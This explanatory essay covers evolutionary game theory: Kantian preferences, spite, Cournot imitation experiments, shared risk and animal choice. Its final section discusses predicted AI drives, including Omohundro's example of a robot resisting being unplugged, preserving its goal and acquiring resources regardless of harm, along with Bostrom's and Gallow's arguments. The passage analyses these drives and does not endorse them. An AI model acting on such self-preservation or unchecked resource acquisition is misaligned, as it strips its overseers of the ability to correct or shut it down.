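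This is reasonable evidence that κ helps to describe how people choose, but much weaker evidence that selection produced it. The theorem predicts that κ equals r, but nobody has measured r for the populations in which these people's preferences evolved, so almost any positive κ would seem to fit. The theorem also describes a population in which everyone behaves like the same type, whereas these people differed widely and also cared about inequality. Supporters can reply that Alger, Weibull and Laurent Lehmann found that when people interact in local groups, preferences over material payoffs combine self-interest, a Kantian concern, and either altruism or spite. This more complicated result makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute.

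People could also have learned to think this way. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) treats universalisation as one of several methods people use to decide whether an action is wrong. Parents who ask "what if everyone did that?" could teach the method to children who have no inherited tendency to use it. Even if selection was responsible, it need not have been genetic. Skyrms (2007) stresses that the same models can describe cultural evolution or social learning.

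The experiment also can't fully separate a Kantian preference from evidential reasoning. Van Leeuwen and Alger argue that if people overestimate how similar their partners are to themselves, this will show up in the beliefs they report. That is true of someone with a single mistaken belief, but an evidential reasoner has a different expectation for each choice they might make, and reporting one doesn't reveal the others. The formula for such a person is the same as for *Homo moralis*, so some of the estimated κ could be a belief instead of a preference.

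A later experiment suggests that the moral concern doesn't depend much on how the choice is described. In *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2024), people decided whether to sell a defective product to a willing buyer. Some decided before they knew whether they would be the seller or the buyer, and others knew they were the seller. People behaved less selfishly when the uncertainty about roles was salient. Describing the choice as a market transaction made them more selfish. According to the estimates, this was because they cared less about the other person, while their moral concern was roughly unchanged. One would expect an inherited preference to be stable in this way, though a principle learned in childhood could be just as stable.

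## Hurting a rival at one's own expense in a small population

Altruism spreads among relatives because altruists meet other altruists more often than selfish agents do. A lone newcomer in a small population is in the opposite position, because everyone else can meet it but it can't meet itself. Any harm it does therefore falls entirely on its competitors, so selection can favour agents that lower their own payoff to lower a rival's even more.

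### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If each wants as much profit as possible, both produce 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

If one firm raises its output to 6 while the other stays at 4, the price falls to 2. The first firm's profit drops from 16 to 12, and its rival's drops to 8. The first firm earns less than before, but it now earns 4 more than its rival, whereas previously they earned the same.

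This lead is all that matters if, for example, investors close whichever firm earned less and replace it with a copy of the other. A firm that produces x against a rival that produces y leads by

(12 − x − y)(x − y)

The lead is largest when x is 6, whatever y is. The only stable output is therefore 6 each, which makes the price zero, so both firms earn nothing. If one firm cut back to 5, the price would rise to 1, and it would earn 5 while its rival earned 6. If one firm went up to 7, the price would fall to −1, and it would have to pay 7 to get rid of its goods while its rival paid 6.

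### Stability in a finite population

The stability test used so far assumes a population so large that a rare newcomer has almost no effect on the average resident. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the test to populations of any size. Under the extended test, a strategy is stable if a single agent that switches away from it gets a lower payoff than the agents that keep it. A Nash equilibrium requires only that the switcher is no better off than before.

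When one of N agents switches strategy, its lead over the others' average payoff is its own payoff minus 1/(N − 1) times the sum of theirs. If a strategy is stable, no agent can get ahead by switching away from it, so each agent playing it acts as if it gave every other agent's payoff a weight of −1/(N − 1). With two firms the weight is −1, so each firm acts as if it were maximizing its own profit minus its rival's.

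Suppose N firms meet at random in separate two-firm markets like the one above. A resident meets the switcher with probability 1/(N − 1), so the harm to the average resident shrinks and the effect fades as N grows. The stable output is 12/(3 − 1/(N − 1)).

| Firms in the population | Weight on the other firm's profit | Stable output | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
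| 10 | −0.11 | 4.15 | 15.34 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 4.01 | 15.95 |

If all N firms sell in the same market, a low price hurts every rival. The weights on the N − 1 rivals add up to −1, and the stable price is zero for any number of firms. But the difference between spite and profit seeking still shrinks as N grows, because profit seekers would charge 12/(N + 1), which is 4 with two firms and only 0.12 with 99.

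### Are profit maximisers the best survivors?

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms are unlikely to stay in business for long unless they behave roughly as if they were maximising returns. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this can be false when firms have market power, meaning that a firm's own output affects the price. A firm that gives up some profit becomes less likely to survive, but it may harm its profit-maximising competitors more than itself and so be more likely to survive than they are.

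For example, suppose each unit of profit gives a firm a 5% chance of surviving the year. If two firms each produce 4 units of output, each has an 80% chance. If one produces 6 instead, its own chance falls to 60% and its rival's falls to 40%. If the firms' survival is otherwise independent, the chance that the overproducer is the only survivor rises from 16% to 36%, while its rival's chance of being the only survivor stays at 16%. If a copy of the survivor then replaces the failed firm, overproduction spreads.

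A firm that cared only about its own survival would keep the 80% chance rather than overproduce. Friedman's argument is safer in a market with so many sellers that no firm can move the price, because overproducing there costs a firm money without hurting anyone else.

### Why a payoff maximiser would not choose this disposition

The spiteful fisher and the avenger benefit from their dispositions because other people change their behaviour in response. A payoff maximiser that could openly choose its dispositions might therefore choose the same ones. It would have no reason to choose a disposition that only lowers other people's payoffs.

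The difference is clearest in a game where no player has any reason to respond to another's disposition. Suppose each of N animals has 10 units of food and can give up 1 unit to destroy 3 units of another randomly chosen animal's food. An animal that does this ends up with less food than if it had done nothing, whatever the others do. Knowing that a neighbour destroys food doesn't change what is best for anyone else, so a payoff maximiser choosing its disposition in full view of the others would leave their food alone.

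Selection compares the destroyer's 9 units with what the others have left:

| Animals in the population | A lone destroyer | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.67 |

Destroyers spread in populations of two or three and die out in populations of five or more. Once everyone in a small population is a destroyer, its members average 6 units instead of 10.

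In the market, commitment and relative success can favour the same output. If a rival sees that a firm is committed to producing 6, and wants as much profit as possible, it cuts back to 3. The firm then earns 18, so its owner might well choose to commit it. But selection for relative profit favours producing 6 even when the rival stays at 4 and the firm earns only 12.

A small population can also favour people who reject unfair offers, even if nobody can tell who they are. Alger and Weibull describe a model by Huck and Oechssler in which pairs play an ultimatum game twice, once in each role. Suppose they divide 2 euros, and everyone in a population of six offers 0.20 and tries to keep 1.80, but one person rejects such offers. The rejecter gets 1.80 as proposer and nothing as responder. The others get 0.20 as responders, but one in five of their own offers goes to the rejecter, so they average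 1.44 as proposers and 1.64 in total. In a population of twelve with one rejecter, the others would average 1.84, more than the rejecter's 1.80. This could explain some anonymous rejections without appeal to commitment, but only if people evolved in groups that small and competed mainly within them.

### Hamilton's spite

Hamilton's rule allows for another kind of spite. When a costly act harms its recipient, the rule can hold only if relatedness is negative. A probability can't be negative, but biologists often measure relatedness against the population average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula

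R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄)

where Q is the chance that actor and recipient carry identical copies of the gene for the behaviour, and Q̄ is the same chance for two random members of the population. R is negative if the recipient is less similar to the actor than a random member would be.

Suppose Q̄ is 20% and the actor can pick out victims who certainly lack the gene. Then R is −0.2/0.8 = −1/4, and spite spreads if the harm to the victim is more than four times the actor's own loss. If Q̄ is 1%, R is −1/99, and the harm has to be more than 99 times the actor's loss. This kind of spite therefore has great difficulty spreading while its gene is rare.

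By this formula, R is zero for a victim picked at random, however small the population. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) conclude that true spite requires animals to direct harm at less related individuals. They argue that indiscriminate harm in small populations is selfish, because the actor benefits from weakening its competitors.

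The disagreement is largely about whether to count payoff or fitness. Suppose the two firms' profits determine their shares of two places in the next generation. By producing 6, a firm lowers its profit from 16 to 12, but its expected number of copies rises from 1 to 1.2 because it earns 60% of the total profit. Behaviour that is spiteful when measured by payoff is therefore selfish when measured by fitness. An agent that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would also produce more than 4, so selection and rational choice predict different behaviour here only if the agent wants profit.

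Spite in Hamilton's sense is poorly documented in nature. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* calls examples "extraordinarily rare", partly because it is hard to show that a harmful act won't benefit the actor later. Harming others is also probably seldom the best way to help one's relatives.

Bacteria that make toxins against other strains are among the better candidates for organisms that harm rivals at their own expense. According to *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms*, earlier models found that selection favours these toxins most when competition is local and relatedness is intermediate. This makes sense because a bacterium surrounded by its own clones has no rivals to poison, while one surrounded by unrelated bacteria has few relatives nearby to benefit.

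Patel and colleagues' requirement may have exceptions. In the model in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, individuals reduce their own fitness to spoil the environment for whoever lives there later, without distinguishing between victims. This behaviour can evolve even in local populations of 50. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) find that harming others to one's own detriment can also arise when behaviour and network connections evolve together.

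### Copying the most successful firm

Firms don't need to die or reproduce for relative success to matter, because they can copy one another. Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that if firms copy whoever earned the most in the last round, and occasionally pick an output by mistake, they end up at the competitive outcome, where the price equals the cost of making one more unit. In the two-firm market, this could happen as follows:

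1. Both firms produce 4 and earn 16. One produces 5 by mistake, so it earns 15 and its rival earns 12.
2. The rival copies it. Both now produce 5 and earn 10.
3. One produces 6 by mistake. It earns 6 and its rival earns 5, so the rival copies it again.
4. Both produce 6 and earn nothing. A firm that now strays in either direction earns less than its rival, so nobody copies it.

The rival in step 2 sees a profit of 15 but gets only 10, because its extra output lowers the price. An imitator compares firms within a round and does not account for how its own change will affect the price.

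*Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (Schipper, 2005) studies markets that contain both imitators and optimisers, which choose the most profitable reply to the other firms' last outputs. It finds that the imitators are better off in the long run. For example, if an imitator's output has reached 6, an optimiser replies with 3. The imitator then earns 18 and the optimiser 9, so the imitator has no reason to copy the optimiser.

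Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that even a tiny difference in fixed costs can undermine Vega-Redondo's result if firms can adjust their output finely enough. A firm with slightly lower costs can move away from the competitive output and still earn the most, so the others copy it. In the long run, the firms spend some time at every output level they could all adopt.

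### Experiments with visible profits

In *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) tested whether seeing rivals' profits makes people compete harder. In the part of the experiment where players chose quantities, they each ran one of four competing firms for 40 rounds. Everyone knew the demand and costs and had a calculator that could find the most profitable reply. Six groups saw only their rivals' average output, while another six also saw each rival's output and profit.

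Profit seekers would produce 74.5 each in equilibrium, and firms that copy the most successful would end up at 89.4. The players' average output was:

| | Saw rivals' average output | Also saw each rival's output and profit |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 rounds | 74.7 | 83.4 |
| Last 5 rounds | 74.2 | 86.1 |

Every group that saw rivals' profits produced more over the last 20 rounds than any group that didn't. Judging by average outputs and prices, the higher output lowered their profits by about a quarter. When firms set prices instead of quantities, seeing rivals' profits made no significant difference. Profit seeking already led to an output of 86.9 in that case, which left less room for an effect.

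The experimenters paid players according to their own profit, so nobody earned extra for being ahead. But Huck and colleagues prove that firms which deliberately maximise relative profit reach the same 89.4 as imitators, so the result doesn't show whether players wanted to beat their rivals or just copied what seemed to work.

Their earlier experiment, reported in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997), suggests that imitation was at least part of the reason. Most players who had all the information moved some of the way towards the most profitable reply, and only a few were pure imitators. Even so, total output over the last 20 rounds was 91.6, compared with 82.6 when players couldn't see individual rivals' results.

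Apesteguia and colleagues also found that competitive behavior in the laboratory is more robust than the theory suggests. Groups of three played for 60 rounds without knowing how their profits depended on output. The profit-seeking equilibrium was an output of 30 each, and the competitive output was 40. Players averaged 34.1 when all firms were alike and 34.7 when one received a fixed bonus. The most common choice in both cases was 40.

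People can learn to stop hurting a rival at their own expense if they play for long enough. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had students play 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. In two-firm markets, each firm's output was 3 in the profit-seeking equilibrium and 6 at the competitive level, and joint profit was highest when each produced 0.1. The median output was 4.54 in the first 50 rounds but only 0.28 in the last 400. Players had stopped copying the most profitable firm and begun to match the other's output. A player then gained little by raising output, since the other soon did the same, and both earned more when they lowered it together.

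Players who remember earlier rounds can notice that everyone used to earn more, which they can't learn by comparing themselves with rivals in the current round. But acting on that knowledge is harder with more rivals. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, a comment on the 1,200-round experiment, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the experiment with two and four firms. Three of the six two-firm markets sustained the output that was best for the firms as a group, but none of the six four-firm markets did. Over the last 400 rounds, the four-firm markets' average output was 22.2 per firm, still above the 19.8 that profit seekers would have produced.

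## Shared risks and choices that look irrational

In the games so far, the type with the higher average payoff spreads. It may not spread when all its members have the same good or bad luck at the same time, even if they never interact.

Suppose a safe type leaves 1.5 offspring per member every year, while a gambling type leaves 3 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. The safe type takes over, even though the gamblers average 1.75 offspring a year, because populations grow by multiplication. Over one good year and one bad year, the gamblers multiply by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the safe type multiplies by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The gamblers' long-run growth is the geometric mean of their yearly growth, which is the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22 a year.

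The average of 1.75 is correct but misleading. After 20 years, the expected number of gamblers is over 20 times the number of safe types, but nearly all of that comes from rare runs of good years. Gamblers outnumber safe types only if at least 13 of the 20 years are good, which has a 13% chance. After 100 years, the chance that they outnumber safe types falls to about 1%.

The result reverses if each gambler faces the same odds as before but independently of the others. In a large population, about half the gamblers then leave 3 offspring and half leave 0.5 every year, so the type multiplies by about 1.75 a year and displaces the safe type.

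### Robson's result

Arthur Robson worked out the general rule in 1996. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, present it for a type whose members leave f₁ or f₂ offspring with equal chance. The logarithm of the type's long-run growth is:

- ln((f₁ + f₂)/2) if each member's luck is independent
- (ln f₁ + ln f₂)/2 if all members share the same luck

The shared version is lower whenever f₁ and f₂ differ, because a loss reduces the logarithm by more than an equal gain raises it.

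Ordinary risk aversion can't reproduce this pattern, because any utility function that depends only on an individual's own offspring gives the two gambles the same expected utility. For example, an individual who valued the logarithm of its own offspring would refuse the gamble when luck is shared, as selection favours, but would also refuse it when luck is independent, even though selection then favours gambling.

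Birch's review, *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, gives a more striking example, also from Robson. One type takes a lottery with equal odds of giving every member 9 offspring or every member 1. Another type takes a lottery that gives each member 8 or 1 independently, at the same odds. Anyone who wanted offspring would choose the first lottery. But the first type's growth rate has a geometric mean of 3 per generation, while the second type grows by a steady factor of 4.5, so selection favours the second lottery. Birch sees this as a conflict of interest between the organism and its genes.

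Rare catastrophes that strike a whole population can also reduce its long-run growth by more than they raise each member's risk of death. Robson and Robalino consider a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of striking each year and kills 97% of the population. It adds about one percentage point to each individual's yearly risk of death, but it lowers long-run growth by about 3.5 points. The population has to grow quickly between catastrophes to compensate, and in a growing population, offspring born early leave more descendants than offspring born late. They argue that selection could therefore have made people discount the future by about 5% a year, even if the apparent death rate was only about 2%.

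The penalty for shared risk depends on when individuals reproduce and die. Robson's model has separate generations, so the population can triple or halve in one step. Robatto and Szentes showed in 2013 that the penalty disappears if individuals reproduce and die continuously, at rates that don't depend on age. Growing at 2% half the time and 6% the other half is then as good as growing at a steady 4%. This is because the growth factor over a short enough time is so close to 1 that its geometric mean hardly differs from its ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of 1.02 and 1.00 is 1.00995, and their ordinary average is 1.01. But real animals take time to mature, and Robson and Larry Samuelson found that once fertility or mortality depends on age, the difference between shared and individual risk generally returns, although shared risk is occasionally better.

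### Tossing a coin

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. One type leaves 3 offspring in wet years and none in dry years, and another does the opposite. Both average 1.5 offspring a year, but each dies out in the first year that doesn't suit it. In a third type, each member tosses a coin to decide which kind of year to prepare for. About half its members are right every year, so the type multiplies by about 1.5 each year.

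An expected-payoff maximiser has no reason to toss the coin, because preparing for a wet year, preparing for a dry year and tossing the coin all give it 1.5 expected offspring. If 60% of years were wet, it would strictly prefer to prepare for a wet year, which would give it 1.8 expected offspring, even though its line would end in the first dry year.

The coin helps the type by turning a shared risk into an individual one, so each member must toss its own. If they all followed a single toss, each would face the same odds as with its own coin, but the type would die out the first time the toss was wrong. The type also needs enough members for their luck to average out. A line founded by one coin-tosser has a 62% chance of eventually dying out, while one founded by ten has less than a 1% chance.

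A fair coin is best only when both kinds of year are equally common. Suppose wet years occur with probability p and a share f of a type's members prepare for them. The type multiplies by 3f in wet years and by 3(1 − f) in dry ones, and its long-run growth is highest when f = p. If 60% of years are wet, a type with 60% of its members prepared for wet years and 40% for dry ones grows by a factor of 1.53 a year in the long run, compared with 1.50 for a type that uses a fair coin.

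In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) prove this matching rule for copies of an AI agent that all face the same uncertain rewards. If one action earns the reward in 80% of generations and another in the remaining 20%, the copies multiply fastest when 80% of them take the first action. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always took the first action. If every copy's luck were independent, all of them should take the first action. If luck is shared in half of the generations, the copies multiply fastest when 88% take it.

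### Does selection still maximise something?

One reply is that selection still maximises the expected logarithm of growth. For each type, this is the logarithm of its average number of offspring in each kind of year, averaged over the years. If years are independent and crowding doesn't affect growth, the type with the highest value takes over. This correctly predicts the winner in all the examples above.

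But the quantity is a property of the type, and an individual can't increase it by considering only its own offspring. Whatever a member of the wet, dry or coin-tossing type does, it has an even chance of leaving no offspring. An individual's preferences can match what selection favours only if they take into account what happens to others.

Robson and Robalino describe a way to do this that Curry proposed in 2001. Each individual maximises its expected offspring relative to the average of the rest of the population, so an extra offspring counts for more in years when others have few. If everyone else plays safe, the average is always 1.5 offspring, and a lone gambler expects 1.75/1.5 = 1.17 times that. If everyone else gambles, a safe individual gets half the average in good years and three times the average in bad ones, for an expected 1.75 times. The two choices are equally good when a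 quarter of the population gambles. The population then averages 1.875 offspring in good years and 1.25 in bad years.

| | Relative offspring in a good year | Relative offspring in a bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Selection favours the same mixture. A type that has a quarter of its members gamble multiplies by 1.53 a year, compared with 1.50 for the safe type. The safe type outgrows a type that always gambles, but not every type that sometimes gambles.

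So the reply succeeds, but only by giving up the benchmark of an agent that cares about its own payoff. An observer who kept that benchmark might conclude that the animals had false beliefs. When a quarter of them gamble, they act like payoff maximisers who think that 60% of years are bad, since the gamble would then be worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5, the same as playing safe. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, reports that variation between generations can select for this kind of pessimism, because poor conditions affect long-term fitness most.

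### Seeds that wait

Annual plants face a similar problem, since a seed can germinate this year or stay in the soil. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, and a germinating seed leaves 5 seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while 80% of dormant seeds survive each year. If all its seeds germinate, a type multiplies by 2.5 a year on average but dies out in the first dry year. If half germinate, it multiplies by 2.9 in wet years and 0.4 in dry ones, which compounds to about 1.08 a year. Biologists call this bet-hedging, because it lowers average growth but also reduces variation.

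Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, tested the idea with 30 years of data on ten desert species. They used each species' response to rainfall, competition between plants and the survival of its seeds to predict what share of its seeds should germinate. Their predictions explained 69% of the variance in the observed shares. The yearly survival of dormant seeds ranged from 27% to 83%, and species whose dormant seeds survived well germinated less, as the theory implies. Species that coped better with dry years germinated more. But the model usually predicted more germination than occurred.

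The theory fits another plant, *Clarkia xantiana*, less well. Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022) used 15 years of monitoring and three years of field experiments to study 20 populations in *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*. Delayed germination increased long-term fitness in only seven of them. The optimal germination rates in their model were two to five times higher than the observed rates, and populations that faced greater risks did not have lower rates. Shared risk probably explains some of the delay in germination, but these seeds delay much more than it can account for.

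### Do people dislike shared risk?

Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which Oprea and Robalino looked for the same distinction in people. Each person chose how many of 50 boxes to stack before a laser fired at a random height. They earned money for each stacked box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25, but people playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

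People became more cautious when the same laser also decided the earnings of 30 others. This happened even when they chose only for themselves. In another version, each person's choice also set the height of the others' stacks, so they might have been cautious on the others' behalf. The extra caution disappeared when the others tended to win if the person lost.

The effect was small. The estimated risk parameter, where 1 means indifference to risk, fell from 0.738 to about 0.726 in the version where one person chose for everyone. The theory is also about luck shared by large numbers of people, so applying it to a group of 31 means assuming that people use an inherited rule of thumb there. People who especially enjoy winning when others lose would behave the same way, whatever the origin of that taste.

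Robson and Samuelson have suggested that people treat control over a risk as a sign that it is individual rather than shared. According to Birch, they speculate that this is why people worry more about epidemics and air accidents than about driving and diet.

### Animals that seem to contradict themselves

Even without risk, selection can produce choices that seem inconsistent. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal that maximises its long-run rate of food gain can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An option it doesn't choose can also affect its choice between two others. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the model's two premises: current options indicate what will be available soon, and at least one option takes a different time to handle from the others.

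A small example shows how these premises can produce a cycle. Suppose a predator that finds nothing special gets 1 unit of food a minute by searching. Occasionally it meets two of the following prey at once and can eat only one at a time:

| | Food | Time to eat | How long it stays if not eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crab | 10 | 3 minutes | 90 seconds |
| Fish | 7 | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Shrimp | 3 | 1 minute | 90 seconds |

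1. Given a crab and a fish, it should eat the crab. That brings 10 units in three minutes, while eating the fish and then searching brings 8.
2. Given a fish and a shrimp, it should eat the fish. That brings 7 units in two minutes, while eating the shrimp and then searching brings 4.
3. Given a crab and a shrimp, it should eat the shrimp first, because the crab will still be there a minute later. Eating both brings 13 units in four minutes, while eating the crab and then searching brings 11.

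The predator takes crab over fish, fish over shrimp, and shrimp over crab. This cycle disappears once the options include what happens next. In the third case, the predator is choosing between eating both prey and eating only the crab. Compared with searching for the same length of time, eating both gains 9 units, the crab alone 7, the fish 5 and the shrimp alone 2, and the predator always picks the plan that gains the most. Fawcett and colleagues make the general point that the axioms of rational choice concern one-off choices, which can include choices between whole decision rules, whereas an animal's choices are part of a long sequence.

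Under the fuller description, the rule can still fail in a new environment. If an experimenter removes whichever prey the animal doesn't pick, an animal that still picks the shrimp over the crab gets 3 units instead of 10. A reasoner who knew about the removal would take the crab. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, note that several rules may work well where they evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new environment, such as a laboratory.

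Starlings seem to make a mistake of this kind. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) found that the birds preferred a source with a lower chance of food if they learned right after choosing it whether food was coming, though they couldn't use the information. They had no such preference when the information came just before the outcome.

Outside the laboratory, early information would let a bird give up on a failed attempt and start another. Suppose each attempt takes a second to start, and any food arrives ten seconds later. A source that gives food half the time, with no early signal, yields 0.5 items every 11 seconds, or 0.045 a second. A source that gives food only a fifth of the time but signals the outcome immediately yields 0.067 items a second, because a bird that leaves after bad news spends an average of 3 seconds per attempt.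 If the bird has to wait the full ten seconds either way, the second source yields only 0.018 items a second.

Changes in an animal's condition can also make its choices look inconsistent. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option itself. An animal can therefore choose differently when hungry than when full without being inconsistent.

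Redescribing the options this way works less well for shared risk. The predator's next meal affects how many offspring it can expect, but whether other members of its type share its luck does not. According to Birch, Okasha shows that selection against shared risk can even reproduce the Allais paradox, in which adding the same payoff to two lotteries reverses someone's preference between them. Counting other individuals' luck as part of each option removes the contradiction. But an individual that wants only its own offspring would have no reason to care about others' luck, so selection and rational choice really disagree here.

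### Choosing without knowing what others will do

Selection can also act on how agents choose when they have no idea what a partner will do. Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, compared several rules across thousands of random games in which two players have two options each. A maximin player chooses the option with the best worst-case payoff. A regret minimiser looks at how much each option could fall short of the best reply to the partner's choice, and picks the option with the smallest possible shortfall. The two rules disagree in this game:

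| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pick B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Two maximin players pick B and get 3 each, while two regret minimisers pick A and get 10 each. Across the random games, regret minimisers averaged 6.63 against one another, and a maximin newcomer among them averaged 6.46. In a population of maximin players, the residents averaged 6.47 and a regret-minimising newcomer averaged 6.65. The contest also included altruistic and competitive players who guarded against their own worst case. Galeazzi and Franke proved that regret minimisation is the only evolutionarily stable rule among all of these.

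The result counts against caution more than against payoff maximisation. Agents who assumed that a partner was equally likely to pick either option, and then maximised expected payoff, also averaged 6.63 against one another. In the simulations, these agents and the regret minimisers survived together, with tiny differences in payoff. Those differences must come from ties or sampling, because the two rules always rank options the same way when each player has only two. In the game above, A has both the smaller maximum regret and the higher average payoff, 6 against 3.

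A preference for avoiding regret is an advantage if agents sometimes can't form any estimate of what a partner will do, and those who care about payoffs then fall back on maximin. Galeazzi and Franke found that regret types were the only stable ones even if this happened just 1% of the time. A payoff maximiser who assumed even odds in those cases would do as well as regret types in these games, and one who learned how partners actually behave could do better.

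## Which predicted AI drives survive under selection

Some researchers predict that advanced AI systems will try to stay in operation, protect their goals, gather resources and improve themselves, whatever their makers built them to do. They usually argue that any system that reasons well will notice that these help with almost any goal. Natural selection can also produce creatures that try to survive or gather food, but only to the extent that this leaves more copies of their genes. The four drives may therefore look different, or disappear, in an agent whose motives came from selection.

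### The argument from reasoning

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A talk on the same subject, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess:

- Self-preservation: a robot without power plays no more chess, so it will resist anyone who tries to unplug it.
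- Goal preservation: a robot with a different goal would spend the rest of its existence on something other than chess, which is a terrible outcome by its present goal.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy, space and time help with almost any goal, and nothing about wanting to play chess makes the robot care whom it hurts to get them.
- Self-improvement: a better algorithm improves every later game.

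*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), combined this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, knowing that an AI is intelligent tells us little about what it ultimately wants. But we might still predict some of the means it would use, called convergent drives, because they raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations.

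Some of the four drives are more secure than others. According to a commentary from IEET, a technology think tank, Bostrom considers goal preservation more important to an AI than survival, because the value of survival depends heavily on the AI's final goal. A robot that wants a bridge to stand for a century has little reason to survive past construction if others will maintain the bridge.

Goal preservation has exceptions too, mostly when other agents respond to what an agent wants. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar exception for threats, in which an agent might add a desire for retribution to its utility function and show the changed function to its enemies. These agents would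 be choosing the dispositions of the honest trustee and the avenger for the same reasons that those dispositions spread under selection.

Omohundro also argues that natural selection tends to remove an agent's weaknesses, but only those that competitors are currently exploiting. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste all its resources driving in circles, and a competitor could profit from its confusion. A self-improving AI would look for all its weaknesses, including ones that nobody had exploited yet. On this view, selection and reasoning push agents in the same direction, and reasoning pushes them further. That may be true of circular preferences, but not in general. Selection also spreads animals that waste their own food to destroy a rival's, which reasoning about their own payoff would never lead them to do.

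### Agents with random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the case for convergence conflates the claim that things like resources and intelligence would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Predicting AI behaviour requires the second claim, which depends on the time and resources required, the risks and the alternatives. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

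To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent with random desires. Each possible outcome gets a random value, under three conditions:

1. No outcome has a higher expected value than any other.
2. Values a given distance above and below the average are equally likely.
3. The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another.

The outcomes are detailed enough to include the agent's own choices, so it might enjoy or dislike gathering resources for its own sake.

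In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to pick those that leave less to chance, if the random values follow a normal distribution. Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome and two others each lead to a coin toss between two outcomes. The agent picks the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32% of the time. The average of two random values tends to be less extreme than a single value, so a coin toss is less often the best or the worst option.

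This bias doesn't clearly favour any of the four drives. Gallow suggests it may even count against self-improvement, since an agent can't easily predict what it will choose once it is more intelligent.

A series of choices gives clearer results. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or change its desires so that it will choose A. Two of the three possible outcomes require keeping its desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps them two times out of three. For the same reason, the agent tends to choose acts that leave it more choices later. If ten prizes appear, one a day, and it can take only one, it passes up the first nine times out of ten.

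Gallow shows that having more choices later can conflict with survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. The agent has only one plan in which it takes the safe option immediately, but many in which it plays at least once, so if its desires are random, it will probably play. Of the four drives, Gallow finds support only for goal preservation.

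The weakest part of this analysis is the third condition. An agent that wants paperclips values two futures equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, even if it survives in only one of them. Its desires about different outcomes are therefore closely connected, and it will try to survive whenever that makes more paperclips. Gallow's result applies to agents that might want anything, including their own destruction. Bostrom's argument is more convincing for agents that want an ordinary kind of thing and don't much care how it comes about.

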